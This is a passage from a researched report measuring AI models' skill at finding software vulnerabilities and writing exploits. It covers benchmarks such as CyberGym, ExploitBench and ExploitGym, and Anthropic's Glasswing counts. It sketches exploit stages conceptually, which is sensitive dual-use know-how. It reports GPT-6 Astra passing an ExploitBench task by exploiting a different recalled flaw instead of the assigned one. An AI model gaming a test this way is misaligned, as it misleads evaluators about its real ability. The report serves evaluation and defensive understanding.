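This debate is older than language models. Spring recounts that the security writer Dan Geer thought vulnerabilities were scarce enough for a buyer to corner the market, while Bruce Schneier called them plentiful. They disagreed about how many flaws exist, whereas Chauvin uses "sparse" to mean that few of them have been found.

Spring goes further than Schneier and argues that undiscovered flaws are unlimited in practice. No general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem). Spring shows that a general procedure for identifying every unsafe state of every program would also solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist. Real computers have finite memory, but a program that uses 3.5 gigabytes still has more than 10^8,000,000,000 possible states, far too many to check.

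This is a good reason to doubt that anyone can certify all software as safe, but a weaker reason to think that any one program has an endless supply of useful flaws. A single missing check can cause a vast number of unsafe states, and one fix removes them all. Spring also accepts that specialised tools can prove particular properties of particular programs.

The older measurements are mixed. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Rescorla that found no clear depletion in mature software, and a 2006 study by Ozment and Schechter that found a decline in OpenBSD after years of audits. But Mythos Preview later found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, so the decline may mostly have shown that fewer flaws were left that the search methods of the time could find.

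*Approaching zero bugs?* (Stenberg, 2026) proposes a test of whether tools are close to finding every flaw. If they are, Stenberg argues, new reports should soon concern only recent code, and the average age of newly found flaws should fall towards zero. Stenberg leads the development of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, and curl's figures showed no such fall in April 2026.

Lbath and colleagues found no sign that vulnerabilities were running out across a much larger set of software. In the CVE list, the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities, new records rose from 39,638 in January–October 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. Where the age of the code was known, monthly reports of severe flaws at least ten years old also rose, to between 6 and 11 times the 2025 rate in July–October 2026.

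These figures suggest that old code has not yet run out of flaws, but they are not evidence that it never will. A first thorough search of neglected code would also turn up many old flaws, and the number of people and organisations credited with finds had risen 2.6-fold, so the search effort was probably growing too. Outside the Linux kernel, the age data cover only 2–3% of records.

The severity of the vulnerabilities found may fall before their number does. In November 2026, an Anthropic scanning service reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs. We might expect this from a heavily searched program that is running short of serious flaws. But the project had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*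 (2026) also reports that, a month earlier, the project had brought a release forward because of one "rather significant flaw".

The count of confirmed flaws could also level off because people can't keep up with the reports. Pesoli and Errico (2026) argue in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that the bottleneck now includes checking and prioritising reports and fixing the flaws, especially in open-source projects. A plateau might therefore mean that maintainers are overworked rather than that few flaws remain.

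### New code

Even if a search found every existing flaw, programmers would keep adding new ones. Suppose they add 100 a month, and defenders find and remove 5% of existing flaws each month. The number of flaws levels off at 100 / 0.05 = 2,000. If better tools raise the removal rate to 50%, it levels off at 200. In both cases defenders end up finding 100 flaws a month, because in the long run nobody can find flaws faster than programmers create them. Better tools produce a burst of discoveries while defenders clear the backlog, and then the rate falls back to 100 a month.

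AI could raise that long-run rate by writing more code. If programmers and their tools produced ten times as much code with the same number of flaws per line, discoveries would settle at 1,000 a month. Code can grow quickly. Stenberg describes a project in which AI agents turned curl's 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust within a few weeks, for a claimed $8,600. Meanwhile, curl's own developers merged more than 300 changes. Most were improvements, but Stenberg notes that any fix may introduce a new problem.

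The number of flaws per line could fall, however. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most errors like the missing check in the shop's picture program. Lbath and colleagues report that on Android, where these languages have spread, memory errors fell from 76% of platform vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. The benefit depends on the program. By Stenberg's count, a memory-safe language would probably have prevented only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities that curl confirmed in 2026.

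Chauvin expects developers to run models on new code before release, so that it ships with few vulnerabilities. Mozilla sees a risk that AI-written code will become too complex for people to understand, in which case the difficulty of finding its flaws could grow as fast as the tools improve, or faster. The outcome will depend partly on whether developers insist on code that people can follow.

### Growth tied to general ability

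Cyber ability might also stay on a smooth curve because it consists mostly of general ability. A model that gets better at reading code, using tools and finishing long tasks will get better at finding vulnerabilities, even without security training. If general ability rises smoothly, cyber ability should too.

Lbath and colleagues found some evidence that progress has been smooth. They rated AI systems on a six-level scale by how much of the work a human still had to do, and found that the best systems had moved up one level at a time. In early 2024, models mostly carried out single steps that people had specified. By October 2025, six months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, agents could find, confirm and patch real vulnerabilities without human help. Record scores on twelve security benchmarks also rose roughly in line with a common trend.

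A six-level scale is too coarse to rule out a trend break, though, because a model could improve a lot without changing level. The researchers also chose to fit one slope to all twelve benchmarks, so the shared slope is partly an assumption. And cyber skill could pull ahead of general ability if a company trained a model heavily on automatically scored security tasks. Even if that never happens, smooth growth in skill can bring sudden growth in completed attacks, through the long chains of steps and strict pass marks described earlier. Dependence on general ability is therefore a reason to expect fewer trend breaks, but it does little to rule out these threshold effects.

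### Why exploits and intrusions could keep growing

Each flaw can be discovered and fixed only once, but attackers can go on exploiting it wherever people haven't installed the patch. Exploit writing could therefore grow for years using flaws that are already public. Chauvin notes that about 4,000 of the vulnerabilities published in 2025 were rated critical, while the US cybersecurity agency CISA added only about 240 to its catalogue of flaws known to be used in attacks. If every critical flaw were usable and attackers lacked only time, they could exploit about 17 times as many flaws without anyone discovering a new one.

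There is probably less room for growth than the number of severe flaws implies. Elze (2026), in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, points out that many severe flaws hardly matter in practice, because attackers can't reach them or would first need to be inside the network. Elze worries that attackers will turn the reachable flaws into working exploits faster, not that AI will find an infinite number of new ones. Chauvin, however, expects exploit writing to decline eventually as usable vulnerabilities run out.

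Live intrusions depend even less on new discoveries. Elze writes that most organisations are still breached through stolen passwords, phishing, exposed systems and networks that intruders can move through too easily. A picture program with no flaws would not protect a shop whose administrator enters a password on a fake website. Organisations also recreate these weaknesses whenever they hire people or add systems. Chauvin adds that many small targets have been safe mainly because attackers lacked time for them, and AI agents could remove that protection.

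Changes in how systems are built may limit such attacks more than a shortage of flaws does. Elze gives the example of criminals who broke into large retailers and copied card details from the memory of their payment systems. Chip cards and stronger encryption made the stolen data much less useful, so the attack stopped being profitable. But Elze notes that when defenders make one kind of attack too expensive, attackers usually move to another.

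## How tests of vulnerability finding work and what they show

Testers can measure how well a model finds vulnerabilities by using known flaws or by letting it search real software for new ones. With known flaws, they can calculate what share the model found, but the answers may have been in the model's training data. Searching for new flaws avoids that problem but produces only a count, because nobody knows how many the model missed. Most claims about Mythos Preview's skill at discovery rest on such counts.

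### CyberGym

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. Google's fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, had found all of them, and developers had already fixed them. Several AI companies publish their models' scores on the benchmark.

In the main version of the test, called Level 1, the agent receives the source code as it stood just before the fix, a working copy of the program and a short description of the flaw. The description has a median length of 24 words, while the median project has about 387,000 lines of code. The agent must produce an input that makes the program crash because of that flaw. It can submit an input, read the program's output, then revise the input and try again.

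For the shop's picture program, the description might mention the missing size check. The agent would have to find the code that loads the picture, work out how an uploaded file reaches it, and make a file that crashes the program.

The scoring system then runs the file on two copies of the program, from just before and just after the fix. Both copies contain a sanitizer, a tool that monitors how a program uses memory and crashes it when something goes wrong. The agent succeeds only if its file crashes the old copy but not the new one. A file that crashes both has probably triggered a different flaw, since the fix made no difference. The task ends at the crash, so the score doesn't measure whether the model could write a working exploit, which other benchmarks test.

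Three other levels give the agent more or less help. Level 2 adds details of where the program crashes, and Level 3 adds the patch, which an attacker working on an N-day would have. Level 0 removes the description, so it comes closest to real discovery. GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9% of the flaws with the description and 3.5% without it.

Wang and colleagues also had two models search the current versions of 431 projects without any hints. GPT-4.1 found 7 previously unknown vulnerabilities and GPT-5 found 22. GPT-5 had also done better at reproducing known vulnerabilities. This suggests that the benchmark measures something relevant to finding new ones, but two models are too few to establish a pattern.

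Scores on Level 1 rose quickly. The first two scores in the table come from Wang and colleagues, and the rest come from a reference page, also titled *CyberGym*, that lists Anthropic's results.

| Model | Level 1 score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.9% |
| GPT-5 with high reasoning effort | 22.0% (on 300 of the tasks) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% |
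| Mythos Preview | 83% |

On these figures, Opus 4.6 gained 16 points over Opus 4.5, and Mythos Preview gained another 16. But Epoch AI uses 74% for Opus 4.6, to match a note in Anthropic's documentation for a later model. With that figure, the gains are 23 points and then 9, so the larger advance came with Opus 4.6. Scores also depend on test settings. GPT-5 scored only 7.7% with minimal reasoning effort, barely a third of its score with high effort.

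By August 2026, several companies were claiming scores above 90%, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* by the security company depthfirst. The company considers Level 1 saturated because some of the remaining failures come from faults in the test, such as a description that doesn't match the patch. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw. It also suspects that the instructions don't make clear enough that only the described flaw counts, since leading models can crash the program in over 95% of tasks if any flaw counts. A model that scores 95% may therefore be no better at finding vulnerabilities than one that scores 90%.

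The same research group has since built a broader test, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), in which agents must discover a flaw, prove that it exists and write a patch. It uses 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects.

### Answers in the training data

Every flaw in CyberGym was public before the benchmark appeared, so a model might have read the bug report or the fix during training. To check, Wang and colleagues compared each model's success on flaws disclosed before and after its training data ended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 11.9% of the older flaws and 12.5% of the newer ones, while GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.7% of the older and 5.6% of the newer. Neither difference was statistically significant, but GPT-4.1 reproduced only eight of its 142 newer flaws, and with numbers this small the comparison could easily have missed a real effect.

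This check won't work for recent models. CyberGym's newest flaw dates from April 2025, so the benchmark has no flaws from after their training data ends to use as a comparison. CyberBench, from the evaluation company Vals AI, partly solves this problem by scoring crashes in the same way on newer flaws. GLM 5.3 Flash, a cheap model in the middle of the rankings, solved 68% of them at $0.28 per task. Memorised CyberGym answers can't explain that result, although the newest models may have seen some of CyberBench's flaws too.

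CyberBench also shows that a low score doesn't always mean low ability. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55% and GPT-6 Astra 41%, both below much smaller models. It seems more likely that safeguards made them refuse or abandon some tasks than that they are worse at reading code.

Carlini and colleagues said a main reason for testing Mythos Preview on zero-days was that it might have memorised answers about known flaws. The model can't have learned about a flaw in training if nobody knew about it yet.

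### The AI Cyber Challenge

Another way to avoid leaked answers is to plant new flaws in real software. DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, did this in its two-year AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. The seven finalists built systems that had to find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the organisers planted 63 flaws in open-source C and Java projects, and the systems analysed 54 million lines of code. Teams scored points for proving that a flaw existed, patching it quickly, judging bug reports correctly and keeping their submissions accurate.

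Together, the teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws, so some accounts give lower percentages. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% and patched 25%. These figures combine all the teams' results, so the best single system may have done worse. Between the two rounds, the teams rebuilt their systems and the models improved, and we can't tell how much each contributed to the gain.

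The systems also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the semifinal systems had found one. The final covered 28 projects and the semifinal only 5, so the number of real flaws found per project roughly tripled. Unlike the planted flaws, the real ones have no known total, so nobody can calculate what share the systems found.

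DARPA gives the average cost as about $152 per competition task. The competition's final cost about $359,000 for computing and models, or roughly $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws the teams found. The cost per flaw is much higher partly because several teams paid to find the same flaws, and it also includes the cost of the patches.

### Searches of real software

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a much larger search. It reported in May 2026 that about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software. Anthropic was also scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects, and has published more detail about that work.

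Confirmation begins with a sanitizer, as in CyberGym. Carlini and colleagues report that maintainers confirmed all 112 Firefox bugs that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, had found with this method. But sanitizers mainly catch memory errors. If a program lets someone log in without a password, nothing crashes, so a person usually has to judge whether the report is right. Anthropic therefore pays six outside security firms to reproduce findings and assess their severity.

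A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) gives the totals for open-source software at 2 November 2026, including findings from its other models.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models produced | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Candidates that those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Reports sent to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reports sent without that review | 3,225 |
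| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed, which implies a false-positive rate of about 6%. The rate may be different for the rest, because the firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates and Anthropic prioritises those it considers most severe. The definition of a "real" finding is also generous, since it includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

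Maintainers can be stricter. Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities when it first examined curl. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that curl's maintainers accepted one, classed another as an ordinary bug and rejected three as false positives. Five reports are too few to estimate a rate, and curl is one of the most heavily examined programs in the world.

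The cost per finding can only be estimated roughly. Carlini and colleagues found several dozen flaws in their $20,000 search of OpenBSD. If that means between 24 and 60, each cost roughly $330 to $830. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and produced several important vulnerabilities and many lesser ones. The run that found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but this figure is misleading because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. None of these amounts includes the cost of the people who checked the reports.

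At least one other system has had results like Mythos Preview's. AISLE, a security startup, has run its own AI system on open-source software since mid-2025. AISLE's Stanislav Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the system found all 12 vulnerabilities fixed in one security release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Some were more than 25 years old. AISLE counts a finding as a success when the software's maintainers accept it, which is a stricter test than confirmation by a firm the finder hired. AISLE used models from several companies, and Fort says Anthropic's did not consistently do better than the others.

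### Why raw counts mislead

By October 2026 the counts had become very large. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, based on a survey of some of the partners. Comparing this total with the 18 real flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge does not show that models had become thousands of times better.

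One reason is spending, which Epoch AI could not rule out as the cause of the spring's spike in published flaws. Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free usage. We don't know how much of it the partners used, so we can't calculate a cost per finding.

The number of flaws a model finds also depends on how many the code contains. Suppose two equally good models each find 80% of the flaws in a program. If one searches a program that nobody has examined before, with 100 flaws, and the other searches a well-tested program with 10, they will find 80 and 8. Judged by those counts, the first model would look ten times better. A new model will have a similar advantage over older models if it searches neglected code, and a disadvantage if it searches code they have already searched.

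Counts of severe vulnerabilities depend on who rates them. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that human experts had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. By May, outside reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical, and had confirmed only 62% at that level. Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, later found that the model had rated 91.5% of the findings high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that high. Maintainers probably know best whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, but their ratings covered only the small share of findings that had become public.

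Duplicates inflate the totals too. In Wang and colleagues' own search, GPT-5's 56 crashes came from 22 distinct vulnerabilities. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of findings it has reported or plans to report. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted more than 1,600 duplicates among the ledger's 7,349 entries, over a fifth. Anthropic's glossary applies the label to findings that repeat another of its own, although VulnCheck takes the duplicates as a sign that other people found the flaws first while Anthropic waited to report them. The 37,966 candidates, most of which nobody has reviewed, may well contain many more repeats.

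Others sometimes fix a flaw before Anthropic reports it. Garrity counted 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had already patched, and VulnCheck describes an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic's report. These cases are still evidence that the model can find real flaws, but they don't increase the total number of flaws fixed.

VulnCheck's audit counts candidates that maintainers had never been told about and so couldn't fix. It divides 217 fixes by all 37,966 candidates and calls the result a "staggering failure", but Anthropic had sent maintainers only 5,087 reports. Anthropic's dashboard also gives 629 fixes, and neither side has explained the discrepancy. The number of fixes depends heavily on how much time maintainers have, so it is a poor measure of how well a model finds vulnerabilities.

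Outsiders can't check some counts. Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that IBM and Red Hat fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in Java libraries, but the companies didn't name the libraries or say how severe the flaws were. Anthropic at least publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding in its ledger, so that when it later releases the details, outsiders can check that it hasn't changed them.

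### What small models could recognise

Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fort tested whether much cheaper models could recognise the flaws that the company had publicised. Fort gave eight models the faulty function from the operating system FreeBSD, told them that it handled data from the network, and asked them to look for security problems. All eight found the flaw. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

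The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder, because it depends on how the computer compares very large numbers. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120b worked out the whole problem in one answer, and Kimi K2, also open-weight, came close. Qwen3 32B, which had done well on the FreeBSD flaw, classified the OpenBSD code as safe. A third test used harmless code that looks vulnerable. Several small models correctly classified it as safe, while many large, expensive ones did not. Fort concludes that ability in this field is "jagged", meaning it doesn't rise steadily with a model's size or price.

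One objection to these tests is that Fort had already done the search. A commenter in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compares this to looking for a needle beside a single straw instead of in a haystack. Fort acknowledges this limit and says the tests don't show that small models can find and exploit such a flaw on their own.

False alarms make the difference between recognising a flaw and searching for one much larger. Fort gave six models the FreeBSD function before and after the fix, running each model three times on each version. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty version but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the fixed version. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time.

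Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and 10 of them are faulty. A model that flags all 10 and two-thirds of the sound ones produces about 6,670 reports, of which only one in 667 is real. Repaired functions are unusually hard to classify because they look so much like the faulty ones. But even if the model flagged only 5% of the sound functions, about 500 of its 510 reports would be wrong.

An agent can discard most of those mistakes if it can build an input that crashes the program, because no such input exists for a false alarm. CyberGym measures this skill, and models have improved at it a great deal. A small model may therefore recognise a flaw as well as Mythos Preview does and still be much less useful for searching a whole codebase.

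Fort answers that the surrounding system can do this filtering, and that many cheap models searching everywhere will find more vulnerabilities than a single brilliant model that has to guess where to look. AISLE builds such a system, so Fort has an interest in this conclusion, as Anthropic does in the opposite one. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* provides some evidence for this view, reporting that AISLE found three more vulnerabilities in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished scanning it. This shows that Anthropic's search was incomplete, but not that a small model could have replaced Mythos Preview in that search.

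The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, goes further than Fort and denies that Mythos Preview finds vulnerabilities better than other models. The best evidence against this is an internal Anthropic test that used the same targets for every model. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in data, across roughly 1,000 open-source projects. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275 crashes in the two least severe categories, while Mythos Preview caused 595. That is a little more than double, a much smaller increase than the headline counts suggest. However, the test didn't include the small models, and the older models ran without a specialised system like AISLE's.

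## How tests of exploit writing work and what they show

CyberGym's tasks end at a crash. Cheng and colleagues point out that a crash shows only that a flaw exists and that an input can reach it. Tests of exploit writing measure the work that remains after a crash, and the leading models of 2026 differ far more in how well they do this work than in how well they cause crashes.

### From a crash to control

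In the shop example, an attacker who wants more than a crash must make the picture file's extra data change something useful, such as the program's record of what to do next. Modern systems make this harder by loading programs at random places in memory, so the attacker doesn't know where anything is. Many also run risky code in a sandbox, which limits what the code can touch even after an attacker controls it. An attacker therefore usually gains abilities one at a time, first learning some memory addresses, then reading and changing memory at will, then escaping the sandbox, and finally running commands.

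Many real flaws never take an attacker that far. Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw Mythos Preview found in software that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart. The flaw let one customer's machine write to the host computer's memory, but the model could not build a working exploit. After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, Mythos Preview also found flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but it could not exploit any of them because of the kernel's other defences. It did better at attacks that started from an ordinary account on the machine, combining two to four flaws to gain full control in nearly a dozen cases.

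### What models could do in January 2026

*On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) tested agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The agents had to exploit a zero-day in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages. They faced six scenarios with different defences and goals, such as opening a command line or writing a file. The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four.

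Most scenarios took less than an hour. A run of 30 million tokens with Opus 4.5 cost about $30. In the hardest scenario, GPT-5.2 had to write a file even though several modern defences were enabled and Heelan had removed all of QuickJS's file functions. The successful run used 50 million tokens, took just over three hours and cost about $50. Including the other agents Heelan ran in parallel, the cost was closer to $150.

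Heelan concluded that the number of tokens a group could use, not the number of hackers it employed, would soon limit its ability to write exploits. This requires an agent that can search for solutions without human help and a fast, reliable way to check them, and exploit writing meets both conditions.

Two caveats apply to these results. QuickJS has about a tenth as much code as the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, and is at most a tenth as complex. The agents also relied on known gaps in the defences rather than inventing new ways to defeat them, although human exploit writers usually rely on known gaps too. Heelan urged AI companies to use billions of tokens to attack real, well-defended software and to publish the results, even if they found no exploits.

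Cheng and colleagues wrote in May that the best models of February could barely develop exploits in simulated scenarios with most defences disabled. That claim looks too strong, because Heelan's agents had already beaten several defences at once, though in a much smaller program. Some of the skill therefore existed before Mythos Preview, and part of the change in April may have been that models could now apply it to much larger targets.

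### Anthropic's comparisons of its own models

Anthropic's best-known comparison used flaws in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, which Mozilla had since fixed. Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control of the processor in another 29 attempts. These figures count attempts, so the 181 successes may include many exploits for the same few flaws. Anthropic had called the earlier exploits "crude" because they worked only in a test setup without the browser's sandbox.

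In Anthropic's test on about 7,000 entry points, Mythos Preview caused roughly twice as many minor crashes as Opus 4.6, and the gap was much wider for severe ones. Mythos Preview reached the top of the test's five-step scale, where an attacker fully controls what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets. Opus 4.6's most severe result was a single crash at the third step.

The N-day experiments by Xiao and colleagues show a similar gap on software without available source code. They used 21 Windows kernel flaws that Microsoft patched in January and February 2026, after every tested model's training data ended. Each model received the program before and after the patch, an automatic reconstruction of its code, and Microsoft's public notice. It had to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control of a Windows machine. The researchers then rebuilt each exploit and ran it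 on a fresh machine.

| Model | Windows flaws it could use to cause a crash | Windows flaws it could use to take full control |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 13 | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 18 | 8 |

The eight exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Opus 4.8 scored zero, but in several attempts it could read and change the kernel's memory and had worked out where the kernel was. It failed to combine these abilities into a complete attack. A test that recorded only full control would score these attempts the same as ones in which the model never found the flaw.

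Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. The model chose 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. Its training data may have covered some of these flaws, but the researchers doubt that this explains the result, because the model's exploits for new flaws were about as sophisticated.

Anthropic has also measured exploits by the money they would bring in. Its SCONE-bench uses smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 contracts that attackers had exploited in 2026. In simulation, Mythos Preview took $35 million, $15 million more than the next-best model. The best total had doubled about every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5. That rate is a poor guide to skill, because the total depends on how much money each contract held, and a single contract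 can account for most of it. Mythos Preview also exploited all 12 contracts, so later models have little room to improve on this set.

### ExploitBench

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) records how far an agent gets even when it doesn't finish an exploit. Its 41 tasks use known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and several other browsers. The agent receives the source code, a short description of the flaw, the patch that fixed it and the usual development tools, but no input that triggers the flaw. It has 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one action. The limit is on turns because a limit on time or money would have penalised slow or expensive models.

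The benchmark divides exploit writing into 16 abilities in five tiers. The agent first reaches the faulty code, then makes the faulty version behave differently from the fixed one, usually by crashing it. Next it gains some control over memory inside V8's sandbox, then over memory outside it, and finally runs code of its choice.

Software does all of the scoring. To test whether an agent can read memory, for example, the scoring program hides a random number and checks whether the exploit returns it. The number and the memory layout change each time, and the exploit must work in three rounds, so an agent can't pass by copying an answer from an earlier run.

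The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached a tier in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Some control inside the sandbox | Some control outside the sandbox | Ran its own code | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
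| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.81 |

Mythos Preview triggered about 1.4 times as many flaws as GPT-5.5, but escaped the sandbox using about ten times as many. Cheng and colleagues call the sandbox a "capability cliff". A strict pass mark can't fully explain the gap, because Mythos Preview also gained some control inside the sandbox on nearly three times as many flaws as GPT-5.5.

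The turn limit and the scaffold don't seem to explain the gap either. Weaker models stalled at many different points, often with turns left. When Lee and Brumley added prompts that urged the agent to submit its work or keep going, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13, but never ran its own code. With OpenAI's own scaffold, it ran its own code on one flaw. Mythos Preview did slightly worse with the extra prompts, succeeding on 16 flaws, although it succeeded on 21 across both setups.

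ExploitBench covers only one program, and the patch shows the agent where to look. Even the top tier is not a complete attack on a computer. Cheng and colleagues compare it to controlling one browser tab, from which an attacker would still have to break through the browser's outer defences.

### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of software with 898 tasks. Of these, 520 concern ordinary programs from 161 open-source projects, 185 V8 and 193 the Linux kernel. The agent starts with the source code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw, but normally doesn't see the patch. It must then attack a separate copy of the program and retrieve a secret that it can reach only by running code without permission.

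To pass, an agent must retrieve the secret by exploiting the intended flaw. A second AI agent reads the record of the attempt and decides whether it did. On 58 attempts that experts had also judged, one of the two models used as judges agreed with the experts every time and the other agreed 56 times. Mythos Preview retrieved 226 secrets but passed only 157 tasks, and GPT-5.5 retrieved 210 but passed only 120. In most of the rejected attempts that the researchers examined, the agent had found a more useful flaw nearby. Those exploits would still be useful to an attacker, even though they fail the test.

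Each agent had one two-hour attempt per task, with the main defences off. Wang and colleagues then turned the defences on and repeated the tasks in which agents had succeeded.

| Target | Mythos Preview, defences off | Mythos Preview, defences on | GPT-5.5, defences off | GPT-5.5, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| V8 | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
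| Total | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

With defences off, Mythos Preview was about 30% ahead of GPT-5.5. With defences on, it did more than twice as well overall and nearly six times as well on V8. This helps explain why it looked so far ahead on ExploitBench, where V8's sandbox is always on. But GPT-5.5 did better on the Linux kernel with defences on or off. Estimates of how many months one model is ahead of another at writing exploits therefore depend on the targets and on which defences are active.

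The time limit also affects the measured gap between models. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours, Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes, with roughly 15 successes, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours. A two-hour limit therefore understates the difference between them, and a shorter limit would understate it more.

A model's behaviour can also lower its score. Opus 4.7 passed 7 tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 passed 15, partly because Opus 4.7 often stopped early after labelling a flaw unusable. Refusals affect scores too. The researchers turned off the companies' safety filters for the main tests. With OpenAI's standard filters on, GPT-5.5 could not take a single action in 88% of cases and made no progress towards an exploit in the rest.

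Nobody knows the highest possible score, because some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. Between them, the models solved 239 tasks, or 27%, across all the May experiments, including the six-hour runs. A model that stopped improving at 60% might have reached the limit of its ability or run out of exploitable flaws.

### GPT-6 Astra's perfect score

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), each flaw's score is the share of the 16 abilities that the model demonstrated across five attempts, or 100% if it ran its own code in any of them. The overall score is the average across all 41 flaws, so a model that demonstrated 12 abilities on every flaw would score 75% without completing a single exploit.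 A perfect score requires the model to run its own code on every task.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested, so the benchmark can no longer measure improvements over Astra, or how far Astra exceeded the level needed for a perfect score.

OpenAI suspects that Astra's recall of known flaws inflated its perfect score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled another known flaw in the same version of V8 and used it to run its own code. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview, an older model, had written an unusually reliable exploit for the original flaw. Astra's attempt still counted as a success, but ExploitGym's judge would have rejected it.

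To rule out memorised answers, OpenAI built a new set of 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. The agent had to use the specified flaw to run its own code. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. OpenAI attributes Sol's low score to the 300-turn limit and reports 11.5% when the model ran into fewer limits. Astra was between 3.4 and 7 times as successful, depending on which Sol score we use. Astra also discovered two zero-days during the test and used them in its exploits.

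The fall from 100% to 39% doesn't show that Astra had memorised 61% of the answers. The new test gives no credit for partial progress, and some of its flaws may be impossible to exploit fully. OpenAI also seems to have averaged over repeated attempts, because 39% of 20 flaws is 7.8. On ExploitBench, one success in five attempts earns full marks. If each attempt had an independent 39% chance of success on every flaw, at least one of five attempts would succeed on

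1 − (1 − 0.39)^5 ≈ 92%

of them. Some flaws are much harder than others, so the true figure would be lower, but the change in scoring could account for much of the drop. The gap between Astra and Sol on the new flaws is more informative, because neither model could simply recall a published exploit.

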